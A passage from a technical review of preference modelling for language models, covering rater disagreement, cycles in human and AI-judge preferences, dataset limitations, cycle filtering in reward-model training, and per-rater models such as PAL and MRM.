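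Pooled choices also cannot separate lasting differences between raters from choices that vary at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, include a third explanation for a 50-50 split, that everyone considers the responses tied but has to pick one. Offering a "no preference" button reveals the ties, and asking the same rater twice reveals the lasting differences through a simple formula:

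lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves)

If two different raters disagree 40% of the time and a rater contradicts their earlier answer 10% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula assumes a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's tastes, so the estimate would be too high if raters remembered and repeated their first answers.

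Estimating this separately for every pair would take many judgements. Saravanan and colleagues need about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 single ones to guarantee a 95% chance of correctly classifying one pair that is at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. The guarantee is conservative, but a developer would probably still need to combine repeats from many pairs.

### How many comparisons each rater must make

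The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on whether the response positions are known. If they are, and raters make no errors, each answer at best halves the region where the rater's ideal point could be. Locating a rater to within a tenth of the range in each dimension then takes at least 3.3 answers per dimension, or 33 answers in ten dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues cite Canal and colleagues (2019), who choose each new pair to be as informative as possible and come close to the theoretical minimum for noisy answers.

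Ordinary preference data are less efficient, because raters make errors and nobody chooses the pairs to locate a particular rater. Standard results for logistic regression give a rough estimate. Suppose a rater's personal taste typically changes the preference score by 1, which would turn a 50% preference into 73%, and spreads evenly over all the dimensions. To predict these personal scores with a typical error of 0.5, a developer needs about 19 comparisons per dimension:

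| Dimensions | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 190 |
| 100 | 1,900 |

If the developer already knows how tastes vary across the population, about 15 per dimension are enough. Weaker tastes require more.

With too few comparisons, a perfect fit is weak evidence for the model. Each comparison divides the space with a plane, and the number of regions is the number of answer patterns that some ideal point can reproduce. For 2K + 1 separate pairs in K dimensions, that is exactly half of all possible patterns. A rater who answered 21 such comparisons by tossing a coin would therefore have an even chance of fitting a ten-dimensional model perfectly.

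Internal unfolding also needs many judgements of every response. Chen and colleagues prove that their method works in the limit if the total number of answers exceeds (N + J) log(NJ), for N people, J items and a fixed number of dimensions. For 1,000 people and 5,000 items, this is about 93,000 answers, or 93 per person and 19 per item. The error bound shrinks slowly at this threshold, so estimating positions accurately may require many more answers.

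Developers rarely have two raters judge the same pair of responses, so an unfolding model for language models cannot estimate a separate position for each response. It has to calculate positions from the text instead, and it needs a space with few dimensions unless each rater makes hundreds of comparisons.

### Ideal points or "more is better"

A good fit from an unfolding program does not establish that people respond by ideal point. Many attitude and personality questionnaires assume that more of a trait always brings more agreement. An ideal-point model instead predicts that people at both extremes will reject a statement such as "I am about as tidy as most people". Agree-or-disagree answers can show this pattern directly if there is a separate measure of where people fall on the scale.

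Comparisons are less revealing. Some responses are simply better than others for everyone, so a developer may want to add a shared quality score q(y) to the ideal-point model. A rater's score for response y is then

q(y) − ‖θ − y‖² = [ q(y) − ‖y‖² ] + 2θ·y − ‖θ‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect choices. The bracket is another quality score shared by all raters, and 2θ·y is a weighted sum. If the quality score can take any value for each response, an ideal-point model therefore makes the same predictions as a vector model with the same number of dimensions, and no set of comparisons can distinguish them.

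Without a quality score, the two models differ, but an ideal-point model then has to represent general quality as closeness to most raters. Something similar may have happened when Chen and colleagues fitted an unfolding model to data on which of 338 films each of 943 people had watched. One dimension of the map corresponded to release date and the other to popularity. Their model has no separate term for a film's popularity, so the film's position has to represent it.

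A fairer test compares a plain ideal-point model with vector models on choices that were not used to fit them. The vector models should include one with an extra dimension, which can reproduce any ideal-point model. If the ideal-point model predicts equally well, its restriction does not reduce accuracy. Carroll and De Soete instead compared the models on the same celebrity choices they had used to fit them.

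Such a test is impossible if the embeddings all have length 1, as some systems require. As with the three responses on the circle, the squared lengths cancel, and the nearest response is the one with the largest weighted sum. Fitting ideal points to these embeddings without transforming them is therefore equivalent to fitting a vector model. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves that complete, error-free rankings can still determine the positions of raters and responses when all of them lie on such a sphere.

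## What human preference datasets for language models show

The laboratory studies do not show how often raters' preferences form cycles when they compare ordinary written responses. The main preference datasets cannot show this either, because of how developers collected them.

### What it would take to find a cycle

To find a cycle in one rater's preferences, researchers need:

- at least three responses to the same prompt
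- a separate judgement of every pair of those responses
- the same rater for all the pairs
- repeated judgements, far enough apart that the rater does not simply remember the first answer.

If different raters judge the pairs, disagreement between them can produce a cycle. If nobody repeats a judgement, random error can. Seven well-known datasets all fall short of this list:

| Dataset and source | What a rater does | Why a rater's cycles stay hidden |
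|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic | Picks the better of two responses | One pair per prompt |
| TL;DR summaries, OpenAI | Picks the better of two summaries of a Reddit post | Some posts have several pairs, but there are no systematic repeats |
| HelpSteer, Nvidia | Rates each response from 0 to 4 on five criteria; in later versions, also compares two responses | Ratings on a criterion form a ranking, and the comparisons cover one pair per prompt |
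| MultiPref, Allen Institute for AI | Compares two responses that three other raters also compare | About two pairs per prompt on average, and a cycle needs three |
| PRISM, University of Oxford and others | Rates up to four responses on a scale from 1 to 100 | Ratings form a ranking |
| Community Alignment, Meta | Picks the best of four responses | No record of how the rater would order the other three |
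| Chatbot Arena, a public website | Writes a prompt and compares responses from two anonymous models | One pair per prompt |

The TL;DR summaries come closest to showing cyclic preferences, since a cycle could appear among several summaries of one post, but random error could explain it. Rating scales, like ranked lists, hide cycles. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a very large dataset, but its 243,329 conversations come from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used datasets.

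No one appears to have published a count of cycles in individual human raters' preferences between language-model responses. Reviews such as Raheja and Pochhi's nevertheless list cycles among the known features of human preferences.

Researchers have constructed some datasets of "cyclic preferences". *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) started from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It selected sets of three responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third or on the first again. It then labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle, which gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds its test data in a similar way. Such data can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but no rater made the three choices that form one.

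### How many cycles random error produces

Suppose a rater judges each of three pairs once, and the answers are independent. The three choices form a cycle with probability

P(cycle) = p_AB · p_BC · p_CA + p_BA · p_CB · p_AC

where p_AB is the chance of choosing A over B. The two terms are the two directions in which a cycle can run. Coin flips give the 25% mentioned earlier, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. The earlier example of 73%, 73% and 88% gives 6.4% in each direction, or 13% in total.

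| A over B, and B over C | A over C under Bradley-Terry | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 80% | 94% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

The two directions are always equally likely under Bradley-Terry, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1. It follows that the total is

P(cycle) = 2 · √( q₁ q₂ q₃ )

where q is p(1 − p) for each pair. No q can exceed 1/4, so the total cannot exceed 25%. A cycle rate above 25% would therefore contradict Bradley-Terry, but a lower rate means little until researchers know how consistent the raters are.

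Repeated judgements provide that information, because a rater who judges a pair twice gives different answers with probability 2q. The formula above is never larger than the average of the three q's, so under Bradley-Terry **the share of cyclic triples is at most half the rate at which raters contradict themselves**. If raters change their answer on 20% of repeated pairs, noise can make at most 10% of triples cyclic. With 1,000 independent triples, that is 100 cycles, give or take about 20, so a count of 150 would be hard to explain by chance. But if raters remember their first answers, they contradict themselves less often and the limit is too low.

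Researchers can also fit Bradley-Terry scores to the choices, simulate many datasets from the fitted model with the same raters and pairs, and count the cycles in each. If the real data contain more cycles than nearly all the simulations, Bradley-Terry is a poor explanation. This method accounts for how close the scores in each pair are, but it needs enough choices to estimate the scores well. Scores fitted to very few choices tend to be too far apart, so the simulations would contain too few cycles.

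An excess of cycles would not prove that any rater's most frequent choices form a cycle. To test this, researchers should repeat the same three pairs with the raters who produced cycles. In the 73% example, a rater has a 6.4% chance of producing a given cycle again. A rater whose most frequent choices do form a cycle, and who makes each of them 90% of the time, has a 73% chance of repeating it. If the same cycle appears in more than half of a long series of repeats, each of its three choices must have a probability above one half.

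Having the same rater judge all three pairs matters as much as repeating the comparisons. In the population made up of the accuracy, tone and brevity groups, two thirds of raters support each step of the cycle. One person judging all three pairs never produces a cycle, but if three randomly chosen people each judge one pair, their choices form a cycle 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from coin flips.

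### Pooled votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to test pooled preferences between models, but not preferences between responses to the same prompt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested the pooled preferences against Bradley-Terry, under which the preference scores around any loop of models must sum to zero. The part of the preference scores that could not be reproduced by giving each model a single score was larger in the Arena votes than in data simulated from Bradley-Terry (p = 0.008).

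This "cyclic component" can be nonzero even when the majority preferences contain no cycle, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, the scores around the loop do not sum to zero, but the majorities still rank the models A, B, C.

Xing's explanation is that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, which makes some preferences look weaker than they would be after careful thought. If so, Bradley-Terry can rank options wrongly even when every majority favours the better option. In one of Xing's examples, voters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference between A and C, and Bradley-Terry ranks B above A even though a majority correctly prefers A to B.

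Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. They allowed each difference in score to count for more or less depending on how closely two models are related:

preference score for A over B = k · ( s(A) − s(B) )

For unrelated models, k is 1. The estimates of k were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, while the two models' results against other models imply a win rate of 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

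Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). The estimate of 1.37 excludes ties, and it falls to 1.21 when the statistical model includes them. The estimates for sizes and for companies hardly change.

This pattern fits the moderate utility models described earlier, in which people choose more decisively between similar options. Here k corresponds to 1 divided by the distance. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the pattern is the opposite of what limited attention would predict if near-copies are the hardest language models to tell apart. Like any moderate utility model, this one cannot produce cycles. Consistent with this, models that permit cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better.

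An older and smaller set of Arena votes shows some signs of cycles when the votes are pooled. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but the majorities did not put all the models in a single order. Chance variation in the votes between nearly tied models could explain this.

Even a well-established cycle between models would not imply a cycle between responses, because each vote concerns a different prompt. Three models could form a cycle because one is best at code, another at writing and another at mathematics.

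### Why raters disagree

Disagreement between raters is much better documented than cycles. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed on 72.6% of pairs, but agreement can be far lower on subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two texts was more persuasive agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A language model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, but this doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because a majority vote is less noisy than one rater's choice and therefore easier to match. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also makes a fairer comparison, leaving out one person at a time and measuring how often that person and the model each agreed with the remaining raters. The model agreed with them at least as often as the person did in 84.1% of cases.

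These disagreement rates also determine how often cycles appear when a different person judges each pair. If the majorities rank the three responses and are all the same size, the share of triples that are cyclic is exactly half the disagreement rate. That makes 22% of triples cyclic for the persuasion judgements and 14% for OpenAI's raters. A dataset that pools single votes from different people will therefore contain many cycles even if nobody's preferences are cyclic and the majorities form a clear ranking.

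*Diverging Preferences*, the study that found frequent disagreement in MultiPref, sorts the causes into unclear tasks, differences in response style, refusals to answer, and rater mistakes. Better instructions could help with unclear tasks, while differences in taste call for information about the rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so repeated judgements would not reveal these different interpretations. Developers could instead interview raters about how they interpreted the criterion, or check whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

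Other raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Still others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording or the situation brings to mind.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters contradict themselves by looking for repeated or very similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts are. They called a person's ratings of two such items inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

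In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, so a minority of raters must have supplied many of the consistent ones. In 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers judged that in 25 of these 44 cases the rater had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to mistakes and one to a real but unsettled preference.

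Context dependence may also explain some of the PRISM cases. Participants in PRISM rate responses side by side, so they may score a plain greeting high next to a bad response and low next to a better one. They might still choose consistently between any two greetings.

In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent by the 15-point rule. But this figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful, so raters should have scored the two differently. In the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

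In the four unequal pairs, which are more relevant to comparisons, raters scored the less harmful prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points in only 8% of cases. People can therefore use a 100-point scale inconsistently and still usually put two items in the right order.

In PluriHarms, raters with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other raters did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

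The effect is large, but it does not show that the remaining raters were more accurate. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the 15-point rule favours severe raters over those who use the middle of the scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

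### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. An AI judge can compare every pair cheaply, so researchers have directly counted the cycles in its preferences.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. Each judgement was requested three times, and the majority answer was used. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. All three matched human preferences about 68% to 69% of the time, no better than a simple weighted sum of nine criteria.

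Their dataset also contains 1.3 million human preferences, but they did not test these for cycles. Testing most of them would be pointless because about 96% come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments whose labels can never form a cycle. SHP-2 treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. If A appeared later and scored higher than B, and B appeared later and scored higher than C, then A also appeared later and scored higher than C, so C cannot be preferred to A.

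Other studies used different data and counted differently. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the prompts with at least one cycle in RewardBench 2, a test set with four responses per prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and compared the responses of three models at a time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3 models judge UltraFeedback responses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) covers SummEval, a set of news summaries.

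| Material and judge | What the rate counts | Cycle rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-HP-1M, three judges | Triples | 4.7% to 15.3% | 25% or 50% |
| RewardBench 2, several judges | Prompts with four responses | 4.9% on average, 6.7% at most | 62.5% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4-Turbo | Triples | 4.0% to 8.5% | 25% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples | 20.9% to 22.9% | 25% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 70B and 8B | Triples | 7.6% and 10.8% | 25% or 50% |
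| SummEval, several judges | Triples | 0.8% to 4.1% | 25% |

Coin flips produce a cycle in 50% of triples if a study counts only triples that could have formed one. If B beats both A and C, for example, the triple cannot form a cycle whatever the result for A against C. Jahan and colleagues call such triples untestable. Coin flips are more likely to produce a cycle among four responses than among three, because four responses contain four triples.

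Most judges are therefore far more consistent than chance, but GPT-3.5-Turbo is close to chance. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles most often when all three models were of similar quality, which is also when random errors would produce the most cycles. But when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged its judgements over all prompts and both orders of presentation, they found no cycle among 20 models.

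The SummEval cycles are concentrated in a few documents. The median document has none, and most of the cycles come from documents whose summaries differ only slightly in quality.

A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would have no cycles. On RewardBench 2, the same judge had cycles for 2.3% of prompts and judged 76.8% of pairs correctly with one set of instructions. With another set, it had cycles for 6.7% of prompts and judged 85.7% of pairs correctly. Declaring more ties can also lower the cycle rate, because it leaves fewer chances to complete a cycle.

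*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but it uses a different measure, the share of responses that belong to any cyclic group. It also treats a tie as a preference in both directions. If the judge prefers A to B but considers C equal to both, all three responses count as cyclic, even though the judge may simply be ignoring small differences in quality.

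Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a third response affects the preference between two others. They had Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C, then A, B and D. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, and more often when C or D came first in the list. This resembles the context effects found in people, though some reversals may come from ordinary instability in the rankings.

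None of these rates can substitute for a human rate. An AI judge may repeat the same error because of the order or length of the responses, while a person's errors vary from one occasion to the next. An AI judge's cycles, like a person's, may also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes a method for recovering such rankings from a model's pooled choices.

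### Removing cycles before training

Some developers remove contradictory labels before training a reward model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They think human preferences are often intransitive, and they wanted to correct or down-weight labels that create cycles before those labels could dominate training.

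Their process has two stages. In the first, people check a small set of pairs using search engines and language models. Language models label a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The developers then train a reward model, find the pairs it gets wrong, and collect more labels for pairs like them.

The second stage needs no further human work. The developers train a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They then keep a new pair only if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of AI judges. They also tried training on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

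This filter removes all cycles without testing for them, because the gold model gives each response a single score. It removes noise and mistakes, but it would also remove any real cycle in a rater's preferences and many minority opinions. Researchers who want to know whether human preferences contain cycles therefore need to look for them before applying such a filter.

The best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the initial model. But the filter removes ordinary errors as well as cycles, and the developers don't report the number of cycles, so removing cycles could have contributed little to the gain.

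*Taming the Judge* isolates the effect of cycles better. Its method takes the AI judge's verdict on every pair of responses, leaving out ties, and removes the fewest verdicts needed to eliminate all cycles. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A language model trained on these rewards scored 52.7 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 51.2 using raw win rates and 51.6 when cycles were broken at random. These are the best scores from two training runs, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance.

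The smallest set of arrows to remove to break every cycle is not always unique. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle, and each choice puts a different response first. Raw win rates would leave the three tied, which is a more faithful summary of the judgements. If no pair is tied, four responses can form 40 different patterns that contain a cycle, and in 16 of them the choice of arrow is arbitrary.

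Yu and colleagues removed about a fifth of the labels used to train an AI judge, which reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. The judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

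## Ideal-point and per-rater reward models tested on human preference data

Filters that remove contradictory labels also remove many minority opinions. Per-rater reward models keep those opinions and are designed to predict which raters hold them. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) brought Coombs's ideal points into reward modelling for this purpose.

### How PAL places raters and responses

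PAL takes a language model's embedding of a prompt and a response. A small neural network, f, turns this embedding into a position, and training adjusts f so that distances between positions reflect what raters care about.

Fitting a separate ideal point for every rater would take many comparisons. PAL instead fits K shared "prototype" points, p₁ to p_K, and treats each rater as a mixture of them:

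a_i = w_i1 · p₁ + … + w_iK · p_K

Rater i's weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The rater's score for response y to prompt x is

s_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖²

Suppose the positions are lengths, and the two prototypes are at 100 and 600 words. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then has an ideal of 200 words. No weights can produce an ideal of 900 words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not work for raters outside the range the prototypes span.

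To add a new rater, the developer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights to that rater's comparisons. With two prototypes, this leaves a single number to estimate.

In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so that a rater can want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. Each prototype becomes a function g_k(x) of the prompt, and the score is a dot product:

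s_i(x, y) = f(y) · ( w_i1 · g₁(x) + … + w_iK · g_K(x) )

Here f(y) always has length 1, so the model is both an ideal-point model and a vector model, as explained earlier. Multiplying out the brackets shows that each rater's score is a weighted average of K reward functions that all raters share. Machine-learning researchers call such models "low-rank" because K numbers per rater and K scores per response determine every rater's score for every response.

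Like other ideal-point and vector models, neither version allows a cycle in one rater's most frequent choices.

### Large gains with assigned tastes, small gains with real ones

PAL's advantage over a single shared model depends on how much disagreement the researchers built into the data.

| Data | Where the disagreement comes from | One shared model | PAL with several prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
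| Images with colour filters | Researchers assigned one group to prefer red tones and another to prefer blue | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR summaries, relabelled | Raters assigned to prefer longer or shorter summaries | 60.0% | 92.8% |
| TL;DR summaries, original choices | Raters' own judgements | 59.3% | 59.7% |

The first and third rows come from the 2024 version of PAL. The second comes from the 2025 version (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *PAL*), which used labels that follow a simple rule in which most of the ten raters prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one.

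The published version also tested 31 new raters with assigned tastes. Ten comparisons from each were enough for 91.6% accuracy, while an earlier personalized method, P-DPO, reached about 55%. P-DPO treats all new raters alike, so it could not use the ten comparisons. The task was also unusually easy because the labels follow the assigned tastes without exception, so one comparison is enough in principle to reveal a rater's group. Real raters make errors and differ in more ways, so the method would need more comparisons from them.

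With the raters' original choices, five prototypes improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and ten did slightly worse than five.

PAL was also tested on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about a million choices between AI-generated images. On test images that did not overlap with the training data, it predicted raters' choices correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a strong earlier model. PAL trained about 6 million parameters, while PickScore trained nearly a billion. But Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats earlier models even with one prototype, which gives every rater the same ideal point. So the improvement does not depend on representing differences between raters.

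### Do strict instructions explain the small gains?

Chen and colleagues blame the datasets, arguing that raters who follow a strict rubric report the rubric's criteria instead of their own tastes. In Pick-a-Pic's training data, more than one person judged 12,487 of the image pairs, and the raters agreed on 94.4% of them. For the TL;DR summaries, OpenAI kept only raters who agreed often enough with its researchers.

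Raters agree even more in Pick-a-Pic's validation and test sets. These sets contain 2,714 pairs that more than one person judged, and none of them has a disagreement. At the rate in the training data, about 150 would. The process of building these sets probably excluded disagreements, and if so, the sets cannot be used to test whether a per-rater model helps.

PRISM offers a better test of the explanation, because its raters hold their own conversations with language models, some of them on controversial topics. If strict instructions were the main problem, per-rater models should gain more on PRISM than on TL;DR. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested several methods on both:

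| Method | How it represents a rater | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One shared score for everyone | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL | Mixture of prototypes | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | List of numbers computed from past choices | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| GPO | Past choices as extra input | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Written description of the rater | 64.4% | 68.1% |
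| MRM | Weights on shared reward functions, adjusted from a learned starting point | 64.9% | 69.3% |

The best per-rater method, MRM, beat the shared model by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 points on TL;DR, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Cai and colleagues also report higher figures for MRM, 65.3% and 69.7%, but with a newer embedding than the Bradley-Terry model used. PAL did worse than the shared model on both datasets.

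However, PRISM also has much less data per rater. Its 1,287 raters had an average of six conversations each, only half of which were available for fitting. In the TL;DR test, each of 20 raters supplied 150 comparisons for training, and each of 20 new raters supplied 50. The earlier rough estimate was 15 to 19 comparisons per dimension of taste. At that rate, 150 comparisons are enough for eight to ten dimensions, but three conversations may not be enough for one or two. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of having few comparisons. Separating them would take raters who follow their own tastes and make hundreds of comparisons each.

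Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *MixDPO* for the idea that the dataset matters. Their method lets the strength of preferences vary at random between comparisons. It improved overall performance by 11.2 points for one language model, Pythia-2.8B, and the largest gains came on datasets where the method inferred more variation. For contrast, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF as a dataset with relatively uniform preferences. They chose it because it has no information about subgroups of raters, but that does not show that its raters agree.

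MixDPO also cannot represent raters with opposite rankings. The strength is always positive, so averaging over it only changes the curve that maps score differences to choice probabilities. Every response still has a single score, and strong stochastic transitivity holds.

### How many comparisons each rater needs

MRM and LoRe both give each rater weights on shared reward functions, but MRM also learns the starting values of those weights. For each rater in the training data, it uses a tenth of their comparisons to adjust the weights by one small step, then measures the error on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce that error, with extra emphasis on raters whose choices it predicts badly.

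The starting point matters when data are scarce. Without this procedure, MRM's accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. Weights fitted from scratch to a few comparisons partly fit the rater's errors, while a good starting point keeps a new rater's weights close to the average until there is evidence that the rater differs. Removing the extra emphasis on difficult raters lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

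Using more than two shared reward functions brought no noticeable gain. This could mean that raters differ mainly in one way, or that they made too few comparisons to reveal other differences.

Cai and colleagues also found that MRM was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of PRISM raters it predicted worst, and the other methods did no better for their own worst tenth. Guessing would give 50%, but chance could explain much of the shortfall. If a model were right 65% of the time for every rater and each had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would average about 37%. It would be fairer to identify badly served raters with one set of comparisons and test the model on another.

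Simulations suggest how well prototypes can work when the model is correct. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters from three prototypes and gave each rater 100 error-free comparisons. PAL's accuracy was 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. In other simulations, about 40 comparisons were enough to place a new rater. They also found that adding prototypes can reduce accuracy when each rater makes too few comparisons.

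They also prove that, in the distance version with a linear f and a D-dimensional embedding, prototypes make the number of comparisons needed from each rater grow only with K instead of with D, provided that the total number of comparisons is large relative to D². For new raters, the guarantee also requires the number of raters in the training data to be large relative to D². An embedding of 1,000 dimensions would need something like a million raters. The relabelled TL;DR data had ten, so the theorem cannot explain PAL's success there.

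*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies the low-rank idea to the parameters of the raters' reward models instead of their scores. It also proves bounds on how much data is needed, without assuming that all raters share one representation of the responses.

### Does distance add anything?

Once training can change the embedding, there is little reason to expect ideal points to beat a vector model. A vector model needs one extra coordinate to reproduce squared distances, as shown earlier, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a rater's score is q(y) + w·v(y), where q is a quality score that all raters share, v(y) is a list of features and w is the rater's weights. Place each response at (v(y), c(y)) and the rater at (w/2, 0), where

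c(y)² = M − q(y) − ‖v(y)‖²

and M is a constant large enough to keep the right side positive for every response. The negative squared distance is then q(y) + w·v(y), apart from a term that is the same for all responses. PAL's positions for the TL;DR summaries had 512 dimensions, so it could easily spare one.

In practice, one version may still be easier to train. Chen and colleagues compared the two on the relabelled TL;DR summaries, both with a fixed language model supplying the embeddings and with one trained along with the rest:

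| PAL version | Language model | Raters in the training data | New raters, ten comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fixed | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Dot product | Fixed | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| Distance | Trained | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| Dot product | Trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The dot product did better in every case. The researchers assigned 70% of the new raters to prefer longer summaries, so a model that always chose the longer one would be right about 70% of the time. The distance version with a trained language model was only slightly more accurate than that, and 100 comparisons per new rater raised its accuracy only to 74.4%. Switching the embedding to another fixed language model, DistilBERT, raised the distance version's accuracy for raters in the training data from 52.9% to 73.0%.

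The dot-product version also lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance. Chen and colleagues recommend the dot-product version as the default and report that the distance version can be competitive in most settings with more engineering work.

The test also suits a vector model, because every rater wants summaries to be either as long or as short as possible. Ideal points should help most with raters who want something in between, such as about 200 words, and with frozen embeddings. Neither the colour filters nor the relabelled summaries include such raters.

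Later comparisons may not test distances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes its implementation of PAL as giving each rater an "ideal point" but scoring a response by its dot product with that point. This makes the implementation a vector model rather than a distance-based one.

### Ensembles that match how raters split

PAL needs to know which rater made each comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs only the share of raters who prefer each response. It trains several reward functions and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair,

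total weight of the functions that prefer A = share of raters who prefer A

For the accuracy, tone and brevity groups, three reward functions, each weighted one third, reproduce every two-thirds majority, including the cycle. Each function on its own gives a consistent ranking.

Like Regenwetter and colleagues' model of changing rankings, such an ensemble cannot exactly match a cycle whose three majorities average more than two thirds.

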